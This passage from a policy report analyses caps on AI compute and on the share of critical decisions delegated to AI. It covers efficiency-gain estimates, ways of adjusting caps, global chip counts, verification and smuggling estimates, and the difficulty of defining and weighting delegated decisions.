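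The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up, or how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Developers can catch up by copying published methods and training on the stronger model's answers. The 2024 estimate and the main estimate by Ho and colleagues aim to measure the frontier rate, or how far new methods advance the most capable models. The catch-up rate indicates how soon small runs will match existing models, while the frontier rate matters more for whether anyone can surpass those models without exceeding the cap.

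Estimates of the annual efficiency gain still varied widely in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses 3× as a conservative figure, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6× a year. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. The cause makes little difference to how fast a fixed cap weakens, but it does affect which research a government would have to restrict.

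### Would a cap slow the efficiency gains too?

The table assumes that g stays the same after a cap takes effect. It might not, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues model this with a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Efficiency, A, improves at a rate that depends on E, the compute developers spend on experiments; λ, how much those experiments help; and β, how quickly new ideas become harder to find. While E grows exponentially, so does A. If a cap froze E, A would keep growing, but by a smaller percentage each year. With β set to 1 for illustration, efficiency that had been tripling every year would reach 4.3 times its starting level after three years under the cap, instead of 27 times.

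Under this model, an aggregate cap slows efficiency gains more than a per-run limit does, because it also counts small experiments. Any compute a developer uses to search for better algorithms leaves less for training.

The model assumes that experiments, rather than researchers' time, limit progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the computation in the papers that introduced them. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation. If each research team had been limited to eight H100 chips, about half of the innovations would still have been possible.

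Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His compute totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate how much the research used. However, researchers under a cap would economize, which supports his conclusion. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required grew about 2.5× a year, so a cap might slow future discoveries more than it would have slowed past ones.

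Even an algorithm that takes little compute to discover may need a lot of compute to be useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed recent improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Together with estimates from other research, these improvements accounted for a gain of less than 100×, while the 2024 estimate implies 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. The Transformer's advantage over the older design it replaced grew with training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they can explain (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data.

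Some of the measured efficiency progress may really be a result of larger training runs, in which case a cap would stop that part. But the experiments behind this claim used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude beyond that. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers under a long-lasting limit might look for methods that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do. A strict aggregate cap would probably reduce g, the rate of efficiency gains, but nobody has measured by how much.

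### Gains that a training cap may not count

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training, for example by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which uses inference compute instead of training compute. A reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without it. Epoch AI estimates that on some science and mathematics tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly ten times the training compute.

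Longer reasoning costs more to run, which might limit its use. MIRI doubts that this expense matters for the worst risks and cites research in which AI models produced working cyberattacks for about $24 each. Barnett replies in part that if dangerous capabilities required a lot of reasoning, only large data centres could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

Reinforcement learning is another route, in which developers have the model attempt tasks, score the results and adjust it to make successful behaviour more likely. In 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds* estimated that improvements after pre-training could improve a model as much as a 5–20× increase in training compute. But it recommended counting only pre-training, because later stages usually used about 1% as much compute. That advice is now outdated, since developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning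 than they did then. The recitals of the EU's AI Act take the safer approach of also counting compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI describes, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. A regulator who counted only the small model's training would miss most of the computation behind it. Distillation mainly lets small models approach the best existing one, so a cap that prevents stronger models also limits what distillation can achieve. But the cap can't remove models that developers trained before it took effect. The largest open ones take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive.

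Catch-up estimates already include many of these gains, so adding them to the 16× or 60× figure would count them twice.

### Lowering the cap on a schedule

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an early proposal for compute limits and a single international AI developer, conceded that efficiency gains might make a compute threshold unworkable and called for adjustable measures. The simplest adjustment is to write cuts to the cap into law in advance, as the Montreal Protocol does for ozone-depleting chemicals.

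If the law scheduled cuts to the cap in advance, companies could plan ahead and governments would not have to renegotiate the limit every year. But lawmakers would have to guess g, the factor by which efficiency multiplies each year. If they cut the cap to a third each year and g is actually 6, permitted effective compute doubles annually and reaches 32 times its original level after five years. If g is only 2, permitted effective compute falls to 13% of its original level over the same period, and the law prohibits models that were legal and harmless when it passed.

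As a cap is lowered to offset efficiency gains, it also covers smaller computers. Scher and colleagues would leave runs below 10^22 FLOP free of controls. By the figures in *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, could perform about that many operations in a year at full speed. A limit that starts at 10^24 FLOP has to fall to 10^22 in just over four years if efficiency grows 3× a year, or in 20 months if it grows 16× a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must monitor more compute over time or monitor a great deal from the start. Barnett thinks compute limits would become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

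### Tying the cap to measured capability

Regulators could instead lower the cap when tests show that efficiency has improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. If the requirement fell from 10^24 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, for instance, the panel could cut the cap to a fifth of its previous level.

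This avoids guessing g, but the panel can act only after somebody has trained the more efficient model. If g is 16, effective compute doubles during a three-month delay. Developers would also have a reason to hide their best methods or deliberately underperform on the tests, because a good result would tighten everyone's limit.

Individual results can also mislead the panel. In MIRI's data, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with an estimated compute use of roughly a tenth as much. A rule that automatically lowered the cap to match would have cut it by about 90%, although algorithms had not improved tenfold in a week. Estimates of progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show that the same series of models can appear to improve exponentially when compared with one older algorithm and not at all when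 compared with another. Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend a large safety margin to allow for such errors, but this would prohibit a larger number of harmless models.

An adjustable cap could also rise. *Training Compute Thresholds* gives reasons to raise a threshold, such as evidence that the models above it are safe, or a growing burden on small developers. A panel that could raise the cap would face constant lobbying to do so, much as fisheries ministers face lobbying when scientists advise a lower catch.

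### Restricting research on algorithms

A government could try to reduce g itself. Barnett argues that some research restrictions would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could track leading researchers and interview them regularly. The field still has fairly few people who can advance it, so a state that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract notice.

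Researchers can avoid restrictions on algorithmic research by moving abroad, and states that refuse inspections of military data centres would probably refuse to open classified research programmes. Once someone publishes an efficient algorithm, no government can withdraw it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that governments rarely monitor algorithmic research, partly because they lack the capacity and worry about harming innovation. The restrictions would also be much less effective if AI systems could do the research, because interviews with human scientists would then reveal little.

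### How much time an eroding cap buys

A cap that loosens every year can still delay dangerous capabilities. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that better hardware multiplies available compute by 1.5 each year, higher spending by 2.5 and better algorithms by 3, for a total of about 11. A cap that froze physical compute would remove the first two factors, and effective compute would grow 3× a year instead of 11×. The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase would take with and without such a cap, if the cap has no effect on g:

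| g | Without a cap | With a fixed cap | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 years | 6.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 6 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 1.6 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 2.5 years | 0.8 years |
| 60 | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 5 months |

A cap below the current level delays developers for longer. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a cap of 10^24 would be a hundredth of that. Developers would then need about four years to regain today's effective compute if efficiency triples each year (g = 3), but little more than one year if it grows 60-fold each year (g = 60).

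The delay would be longer if improving algorithms depends on experiments. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. The model projects that AI systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and that systems that do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the current trend implies. A binding cap would slow compute growth more than in OpenAI's forecast, but AI systems that can improve algorithms with few experiments would remove most of the delay.

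## Counting compute and detecting a breach

Whoever enforces a cap on compute has to know how much compute exists and what people do with it. The amount is easier to establish, because a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says compute is practical to verify partly because of this kind of concentration and partly because instruments can measure it. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

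### From sales figures to a world total

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate their number. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a database of such estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60% of the total. Most of these companies only design their chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Huawei relies mainly on Chinese factories.

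Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia shipped each quarter by dividing the company's revenue among chip models and then using prices to convert revenue into chip counts. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates 681,000 H100 and H200 chips (90% interval: 580,000 to 797,000), worth about $17 billion at $25,000 each.

The next step is to convert every chip into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the number an Nvidia H100 can perform. AI companies now widely use 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than numbers with more bits. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

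Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total worldwide sales of AI compute at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Installation takes time, so only about 12–16 million were probably running by then. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian trade report on Epoch AI's figures, puts growth in the total at 2.6× in the year to mid-2026. At that rate the total would pass 50 million by the end of 2026.

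These figures are rough. Most of the database's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates and least confident in its Amazon estimates, and it cautions in a data note against taking the Huawei intervals too literally. The database also omits smaller manufacturers and does not subtract retired chips.

It is harder still to estimate who uses the chips, because developers rent much of their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

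| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to about 6.1 million, so a cap on these five developers would probably have covered less than half of the world's AI compute then running. Renting also makes compute harder to count. Anthropic has agreed to rent SpaceXAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The regulator would count it twice if both companies reported it, or miss it if each left the reporting to the other.

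Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese figure is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) uses a different Epoch AI dataset, on computing clusters, and treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. Customs records will also cover less of China's compute as the country makes more of its own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has already overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute, at least on paper.

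### The unit changes the answer

An H100-equivalent measures how fast a chip can calculate, but a chip that runs a model also has to move data between its memory and other chips. Epoch AI therefore built a second index that estimates how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. On this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6× in the year to mid-2026, compared with 2.6× when measured in 8-bit operations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73% of capacity on the new index and half on the old one.

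If a treaty had frozen the number of H100-equivalents, companies could have replaced old chips with Blackwell chips of the same rated speed and served many more requests. But the newer index is harder to write into law. It assumes a particular workload, and in a test with one Chinese model, Nvidia's GB300 achieved only about half the speed the index predicted. Rated operations per second are a worse guide to performance, but anyone can look them up.

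### From chips to operations

A limit on yearly FLOP also requires converting chip counts to operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so one H100 running at full speed would perform 6.2 × 10^22 operations in a year, and 16 million would perform about 10^30.

Real chips do much less, because they are sometimes idle and rarely reach their peak when running. If chips run half the time at 40% of their peak, their utilisation is 20%, and 16 million H100-equivalents perform 2 × 10^29 operations a year. The table shows how much the result depends on utilisation and the number of chips in operation.

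| Utilisation | 12 million H100-equivalents | 16 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 × 10^28 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 20% | 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 2.0 × 10^29 FLOP |
| 40% | 3.0 × 10^29 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^29 FLOP |

The highest figure is more than five times the lowest. The number format matters too, since chips usually perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones.

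A regulator who knows only the number of chips can't tell whether the world has exceeded a limit on yearly FLOP. A limit on chips would be easier to check, but owners could get twice as much computation from the same chips by raising utilisation from 20% to 40%. Similarly, when governments limit the number of fishing boats, owners keep each boat at sea for longer.

### How companies could disclose what they compute

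AI companies know their own utilisation, so one solution is to make them report it. Larsen and Dean call their version Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

A company would first log every job that runs on its chips, including the user, the type of chip and the hours. For research jobs, it would also record the code and datasets. It would link each research job to any other jobs it started, so that an auditor could trace the work of AI agents. For customer jobs, it would record the model, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) and whether the conversation is later used in training. It would also keep transcripts unless the customer's contract forbids it.

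The company would then convert the hours to a common unit. A job that ran for 1,000 hours on one TPUv7 would count as about 2,300 H100-hours. Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and the company would estimate how much of its compute was idle.

It would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion rates and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as something other than capabilities research. Projects that used more compute would be more likely to appear in the sample. An independent auditor would check the disclosure.

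The sampling could catch large-scale cheating. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category belonged under capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If only 2% did, a single sample would do so 45% of the time, but a year of fortnightly samples almost certainly would. These odds hold only if the log is complete and readers can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which the company writes.

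Larsen and Dean consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to cheat. Their estimate of a 6% error assumes additional auditing measures. They worry most about research on outside compute and about misclassified research, since both can happen without anyone lying outright. In the legal part of their remedy, companies would first include the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move it to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements.

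Nobody has tested the 6% figure on a company that was trying to cheat, and Larsen and Dean say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal. If a company's compute quadruples every year, an error of six percentage points under their 15% cap would shorten the delay calculated earlier from about 13 months to about 10.

### Why sorting research is harder than counting hours

Two honest engineers with the same log will count the same chip-hours, but it is harder to tell whether a job improves capabilities, because that depends on effects that may not be known until later. For example, one team might write difficult programming tasks to test whether a model is dangerous, and another team might then train the next model on them. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful to customers.

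Larsen and Dean define capabilities research broadly, which prevents companies from excusing such work by pointing to its safety benefits. But under this definition, a strict cap would also restrict much safety research. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with compute outside the cap.

Climate and ozone law mostly avoid this problem, because a tonne of CO2 counts the same whatever the factory was making. The closest case is the Montreal Protocol's feedstock exemption, which depends on what a buyer does with the chemical.

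### Checks between states

A government that doubts another's figures can't rely on an auditor the other side appoints. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study of several possible agreements, notes that states' acceptance of an agreement can depend on whether they are able to check one another. Some of the available checks are much closer to ready than others.

Outsiders can already use satellite images to monitor the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines at the largest sites. A data centre also can't use more electricity than its connection supplies. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without the other country's cooperation.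 But outsiders can only use electricity data to estimate roughly how many chips are running, and can learn very little from it about what the chips compute.

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number at the factory and every later change of owner or location. It needs no new science, since manufacturers already know what they make. But governments would have to agree to it, and somebody would have to trace the millions of chips already sold. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check for specific registered chips. If a country had secretly moved 5% of its registered chips, a random check of 60 of them would find at least one missing about 95% of the time.

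One private case shows how such a comparison works. According to press reports cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but when Nvidia took inventory, it found only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The gap needs explaining, but it doesn't show where the chips went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

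Meters on the chips are the least proven option. A secure device on or beside each chip would record its work and produce evidence that an inspector could check without seeing the company's code or data. In principle, this evidence could support a claim that a set of chips runs models and doesn't train them, an example from Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary parts, and a rival state with physical access to the chips would have years to look for weaknesses.

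Most existing chips have no such meter, so some researchers want equipment that owners could add to data centres later. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sketches one such system for rival states, but it is a working draft whose author invites specialists to find mistakes.

### What smuggling reveals about undeclared chips

American export controls provide the best evidence of how many chips can escape a legal limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

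The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with the chips alleged in court cases and by journalists to have gone missing from legitimate trade, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases brings the total to about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each probably sells, and gives about 700,000. The two ranges overlap but are wide, and most of the allegations remain unproven in court.

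The largest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible. For the same number of detected chips, a 10% rate implies eight times as many smuggled chips as an 80% rate. Epoch AI's central value of 25% draws on evidence about tax evasion, which may not resemble chip smuggling. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studied six months of government records, also concludes that the true number of smuggled chips is almost certainly higher than the number it could document.

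Trade records offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Mismatches in the ozone treaty's trade data are much smaller in relative terms, at about 6%.

Smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's compute, but they were still sold by companies that report their revenue. Smuggling therefore distorts estimates of each country's share much more than estimates of the world total, and a global cap that counted chips at the factory would include smuggled chips. A secret factory would be a bigger problem for such a cap, but advanced chip plants cost billions and depend on equipment from very few suppliers.

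Experience with export controls may not carry over to a global cap. A cap would give every large user a reason to hide chips, whereas American companies have no reason to hide them from export controls. On the other hand, the smuggling took place without a registry or regular inspections, which could have exposed much of it.

### How much hidden compute would defeat a cap?

How much hidden compute a cap can tolerate depends on what the cap is for. Suppose it limits the world's total compute, and the declared chips exactly meet it. If a fraction h of all chips is hidden, the true total is 1/(1 − h) times the cap. With 3% hidden, the total exceeds the cap by about 3%, which is less than two weeks of recent growth in the world's chip stock. With 8% hidden, the upper end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling, the excess is about 9%, or a month of growth. A cap meant to slow the general spread of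 AI could tolerate errors of this size, provided the hidden stock did not keep growing.

Smuggling matters more under a cap that limits rival countries. The smuggled chips increased the compute that China had imported legally or made itself by more than half, and at the upper end of the range they more than doubled it. A government that had accepted a fixed share of the total would be unlikely to tolerate an excess of that size by its main rival.

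Hidden compute matters most if the aim is to prevent a single dangerous training run. At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs 2.5 × 10^22 operations a year. The table shows how many H100s it would take to complete a run in a year, and roughly how much power they would draw. It assumes 700 watts per chip and another 700 watts for cooling and other equipment.

| Size of the hidden run | H100s needed for a year | Share of the 20 million sold by 2025 | Power |
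|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 40 | 0.0002% | 56 kW |
| 10^25 FLOP | 400 | 0.002% | 560 kW |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,000 | 0.02% | 5.6 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 20,000 | 0.1% | 28 MW |

The last row matches the largest training run that Epoch AI lists as known, that of Grok 4. The smuggled chips could complete about 33 runs of that size in a year if one organisation controlled them all and could connect them well enough, though nothing suggests that one does. The first row is the limit in the treaty drafts by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues. Forty chips draw about as much power as 45 American homes, so satellites and electricity meters would not help detect them, and a treaty with that limit would depend on keeping track of nearly every chip.

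### Does compute have an atmosphere?

Scientists detected illegal CFC-11 emissions by measuring the air, but there is no shared pool in which to measure compute. Its main physical traces are electricity use and heat, which stay near the data centre and look much like those of other industries. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI electricity use at tens of gigawatts, so even 20,000 hidden H100s would add only around 0.1%.

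Analysts can still compare two independent estimates of the same total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* made this comparison for China. One analyst added up China's supply of chips and the compute it rents abroad, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much compute China's chatbots, recommendation systems and other services need, and got 2.8 million.

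The agreement between the estimates is weaker than it looks. The second estimate starts from about 558,000 H100-equivalents of necessary capacity and assumes that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. The article considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible, which would put the total stock between 1.9 and 5.6 million H100-equivalents. With a range that wide, a hidden stock of a million chips could easily go undetected.

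Chip production offers a better comparison. Advanced AI chips need special memory, which comes mainly from three companies, and the most advanced chips come from very few factories. If these suppliers gave inspectors their records, the inspectors could compare the memory sold with the chips made, and the chips made with those in the registry. An unexplained gap would reveal missing chips even if every buyer lied. Unlike an air sample, this check needs the cooperation of the suppliers and their governments, and it can't show how the chips were used.

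A hidden project might also be exposed by its results, such as a model far better than the declared compute could produce. But its owners could keep the model secret, and better algorithms could produce the same result without hidden chips. Large projects also employ many people, and one of them may disclose the breach, so several verification proposals include protection for whistleblowers.

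## Defining a cap on the share of critical decisions delegated to AI

Compute measures how much AI systems calculate, which says little about how much people leave for them to decide. A cap could instead apply to delegated decisions, meaning those whose outcome an AI system settles in practice, whether or not a person signs. The idea fits in one formula:

D = Σ(wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σwᵢ

The share of critical decisions delegated to AI in a given period is D = Σwᵢdᵢ / Σwᵢ, where both sums cover every critical decision in that period. The weight wᵢ reflects the importance of decision i, and dᵢ is 1 if AI settled it and 0 if a person did. If AI settles four of ten equally important decisions, D is 40%. A cap would require D to stay below a chosen figure.

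No published proposal seems to set a figure for this cap across a whole economy. Yang and Zhai (2025) come closest in *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics*. They want lawmakers to define thresholds for how far AI may replace people in essential institutions, measured by the proportion of essential tasks, including final decisions, that AI handles. But they suggest no number and no method of counting. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes maximum "agency levels" for AI systems, by analogy with emission standards. Like per-run compute thresholds, those limits would apply to each system separately, so they would not cap the total across systems.

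A limit on D also does not cap the number of decisions AI makes, because D is a share. An organisation in which AI makes 60 of 100 decisions could reach 40% by returning 20 of them to people, or by adding 50 human decisions, since 60 of 150 is also 40%. A share still suits the worry about gradual disempowerment, which concerns how much influence people keep relative to machines.

### What counts as one decision

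Suppose a bank receives ten loan applications. AI settles four and loan officers settle six, so D is 40%. The bank then starts to record one of the officers' applications as ten decisions, one for each routine step, such as checking the applicant's identity or confirming their income. AI has now settled four of 19 decisions, so D drops to 21%. If the bank had split one of the AI's applications instead, AI would have settled 13 of 19, and D would have risen to 68%. In both cases, the same people and AI systems still settle the same applications.

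The regulator could give each step a tenth of the original weight, which would keep D at 40%. But equal weights give the wrong value of D once people and AI share the work. If AI takes over nine of the officer's ten steps, D rises to 49%. That is too high if the nine steps are clerical and the officer still makes the real choice in the tenth. It is too low if one of the nine is a risk score that determines the outcome, because AI has then in effect taken over the whole decision and D should be 50%.

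A better rule is to count the outcome of each application as one decision. This works for loans, benefit claims and dismissals, where somebody receives an answer, but not for a system that adjusts a power grid every few seconds. It is also unclear how to count decisions when officials write a rule and AI applies it to 100,000 claims. The officials made one important choice, but the AI may have settled thousands of borderline cases they didn't foresee.

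### Which decisions are critical, and what each one weighs

Lawmakers have already defined important decisions, though they did so to protect individuals. Law and the Workplace's *Colorado Takes a Major Step Towards Rewriting Its AI Law* (2026) describes a proposal under which the state's rewritten AI law would cover decisions likely to limit, delay or deny somebody's access to things such as a job. A document from the California Assembly defines an employment-related decision much more broadly, to include work schedules as well as hiring and firing. A worker may get a new schedule every week but lose a job only once in years, so if a cap weighted all decisions equally, schedules would count for far more than dismissals.

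Both definitions also leave out decisions that affect everyone a little, such as a central bank's interest rate or a ministry's choice of which law to draft. These decisions matter a great deal if the worry is that people will lose influence over their institutions.

Weights create a worse problem for rare and catastrophic decisions. Suppose a government gives each of a million loan decisions a weight of 1, and the decision to launch nuclear weapons a weight of 500,000. If AI controlled the launch and people made every loan decision, D would be 33%, and the country would comply with a 40% cap. A large enough weight would prevent this, but then the launch decision would make up most of the total weight, and the cap would hardly restrict AI use for loans.

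Nobody can measure the weight of a decision, so people would have to agree on it. For choosing numerical thresholds, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) recommends methods based on the median, which limit the effect of extreme or strategic answers. If five groups propose weights of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 1,000 for a decision, the median is 30 and the average is 220. If the last group raised its proposal to 10,000, the median would still be 30. The agreed weight would be harder to manipulate, but it would still be a political compromise.

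### When a decision counts as delegated

Laws use several tests for how far a decision depends on AI, and these tests can give very different results. Suppose a company dismisses 100 people. In five cases, no manager looks at the file. In 30, a manager signs whatever the software recommends. In 40, a manager considers the software's score along with other evidence, and the score makes some difference. The last 25 involve no AI.

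| Test | Dismissals that count as delegated |
|---|---|
| No person took part | 5% |
| The AI output was the main basis | 35% |
| The AI output affected the outcome | 75% |

The third test resembles the Colorado proposal's, which covers any AI output that is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. A 40% cap based on this test would prohibit much of the ordinary use of AI as an adviser. A company could meet the same cap under the first test by hiring one person to click "approve" on the AI's decisions.

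If a decision counts as delegated when AI settles the outcome in practice, as this report defines it, the share would be 35%. Applying this definition requires knowing what the manager would have done if the software had recommended the opposite, which a signature doesn't show.

AI can also settle a matter before anyone formally decides it. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can function as decision-makers by structuring the choices people see, even when people keep the final say. If software removes 480 of 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the other 20 and hires one, the software has made nearly all the rejections. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, separate two such stages in AI research. "Direction-setting" means choosing which questions to study and which experiments to run, and "authorization" means approving the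 major steps. People could authorize every major step while AI decided which options they saw.

### Forty per cent of what?

If hospitals, courts, schools, banks and electricity supply are weighted equally, an overall share of 40% could mean that AI settles 40% of the decisions in each sector. It could also mean that AI settles every decision in banking and electricity and none in the other three.

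In the first case, a fault in a widely used model would disrupt all five sectors at once. But each sector would still have people who do the work every day. If those who make 60% of the decisions had to take on the other 40%, their workload would rise by two-thirds, which might be bearable for a few weeks.

In the second case, the same fault would not affect the courts' own decisions, but nobody in banking or electricity would have recent practice at taking over, and judges couldn't do it for them. The damage would also spread to hospitals, which need electricity. But humans would still make all the critical decisions in three sectors, which might make it easier to change course later.

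If companies could trade allowances, delegation would probably become concentrated in the sectors that save most from automation, because they would buy allowances from the rest. Pollution markets have the same problem, known as hot spots, and a single economy-wide figure would not reveal it.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that an overall share can also hide lines of research within one company in which AI leads every task, because people remain slightly involved in most other work. They propose that companies report each category of task separately and flag any line of research that AI leads throughout.

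The regulator would also have to decide whose decisions to count. If a bank buys credit scores from a company abroad, a cap on decisions made inside the country would miss them. Counting all decisions that affect people in the country would miss fewer, but it wouldn't help with decisions about research or defence, which affect no particular person.

### Does harm rise with the share?

A sensible cap requires sound weights, a way to count decisions, and harm that rises with D. Here the weights are already doubtful, and counting decisions is a separate problem. Whether harm rises with D depends on the kind of harm.

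One danger is that many decisions go wrong together. Suppose a single model decides 400 of 1,000 loan applications, and each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that makes all 400 decisions wrong. Now suppose ten unrelated models decide 100 applications each, and each model has the same 2% chance of failing. At least 400 decisions would be wrong only if four or more models failed in the same year, which has about a 0.003% chance of happening. Using ten models raises the expected number of wrong AI decisions from 8 to 20 a year, but it makes a mass failure far less likely, even though D rises from 40% to 100%.

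Algorithmic monoculture is heavy reliance on one algorithm or on very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed mathematically that it can do harm even when the algorithm has no fault. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. If each uses its own assessor, one may spot a good applicant whom the other underrated. That chance is lost if both use the same algorithm, because the second firm to choose relies on the same assessments as the first. The people hired can then be worse on average, even if the algorithm is more accurate than either assessor and each firm does better by using it.

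Using models from different companies may not do much to prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Pistillo and colleagues raise a similar concern that AI systems may have the same blind spots as the AI systems they monitor. Human decisions aren't independent either, because people also share training and prejudices. Correlated errors therefore justify a limit on how much depends on any one model or family of models, which is a different number from D.

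A second danger is that people lose the skill to decide for themselves. Yang and Zhai expect this in programming if companies employ only AI programmers, but they give no data. The best-known evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else, such as the doctors' workload, may also have changed.

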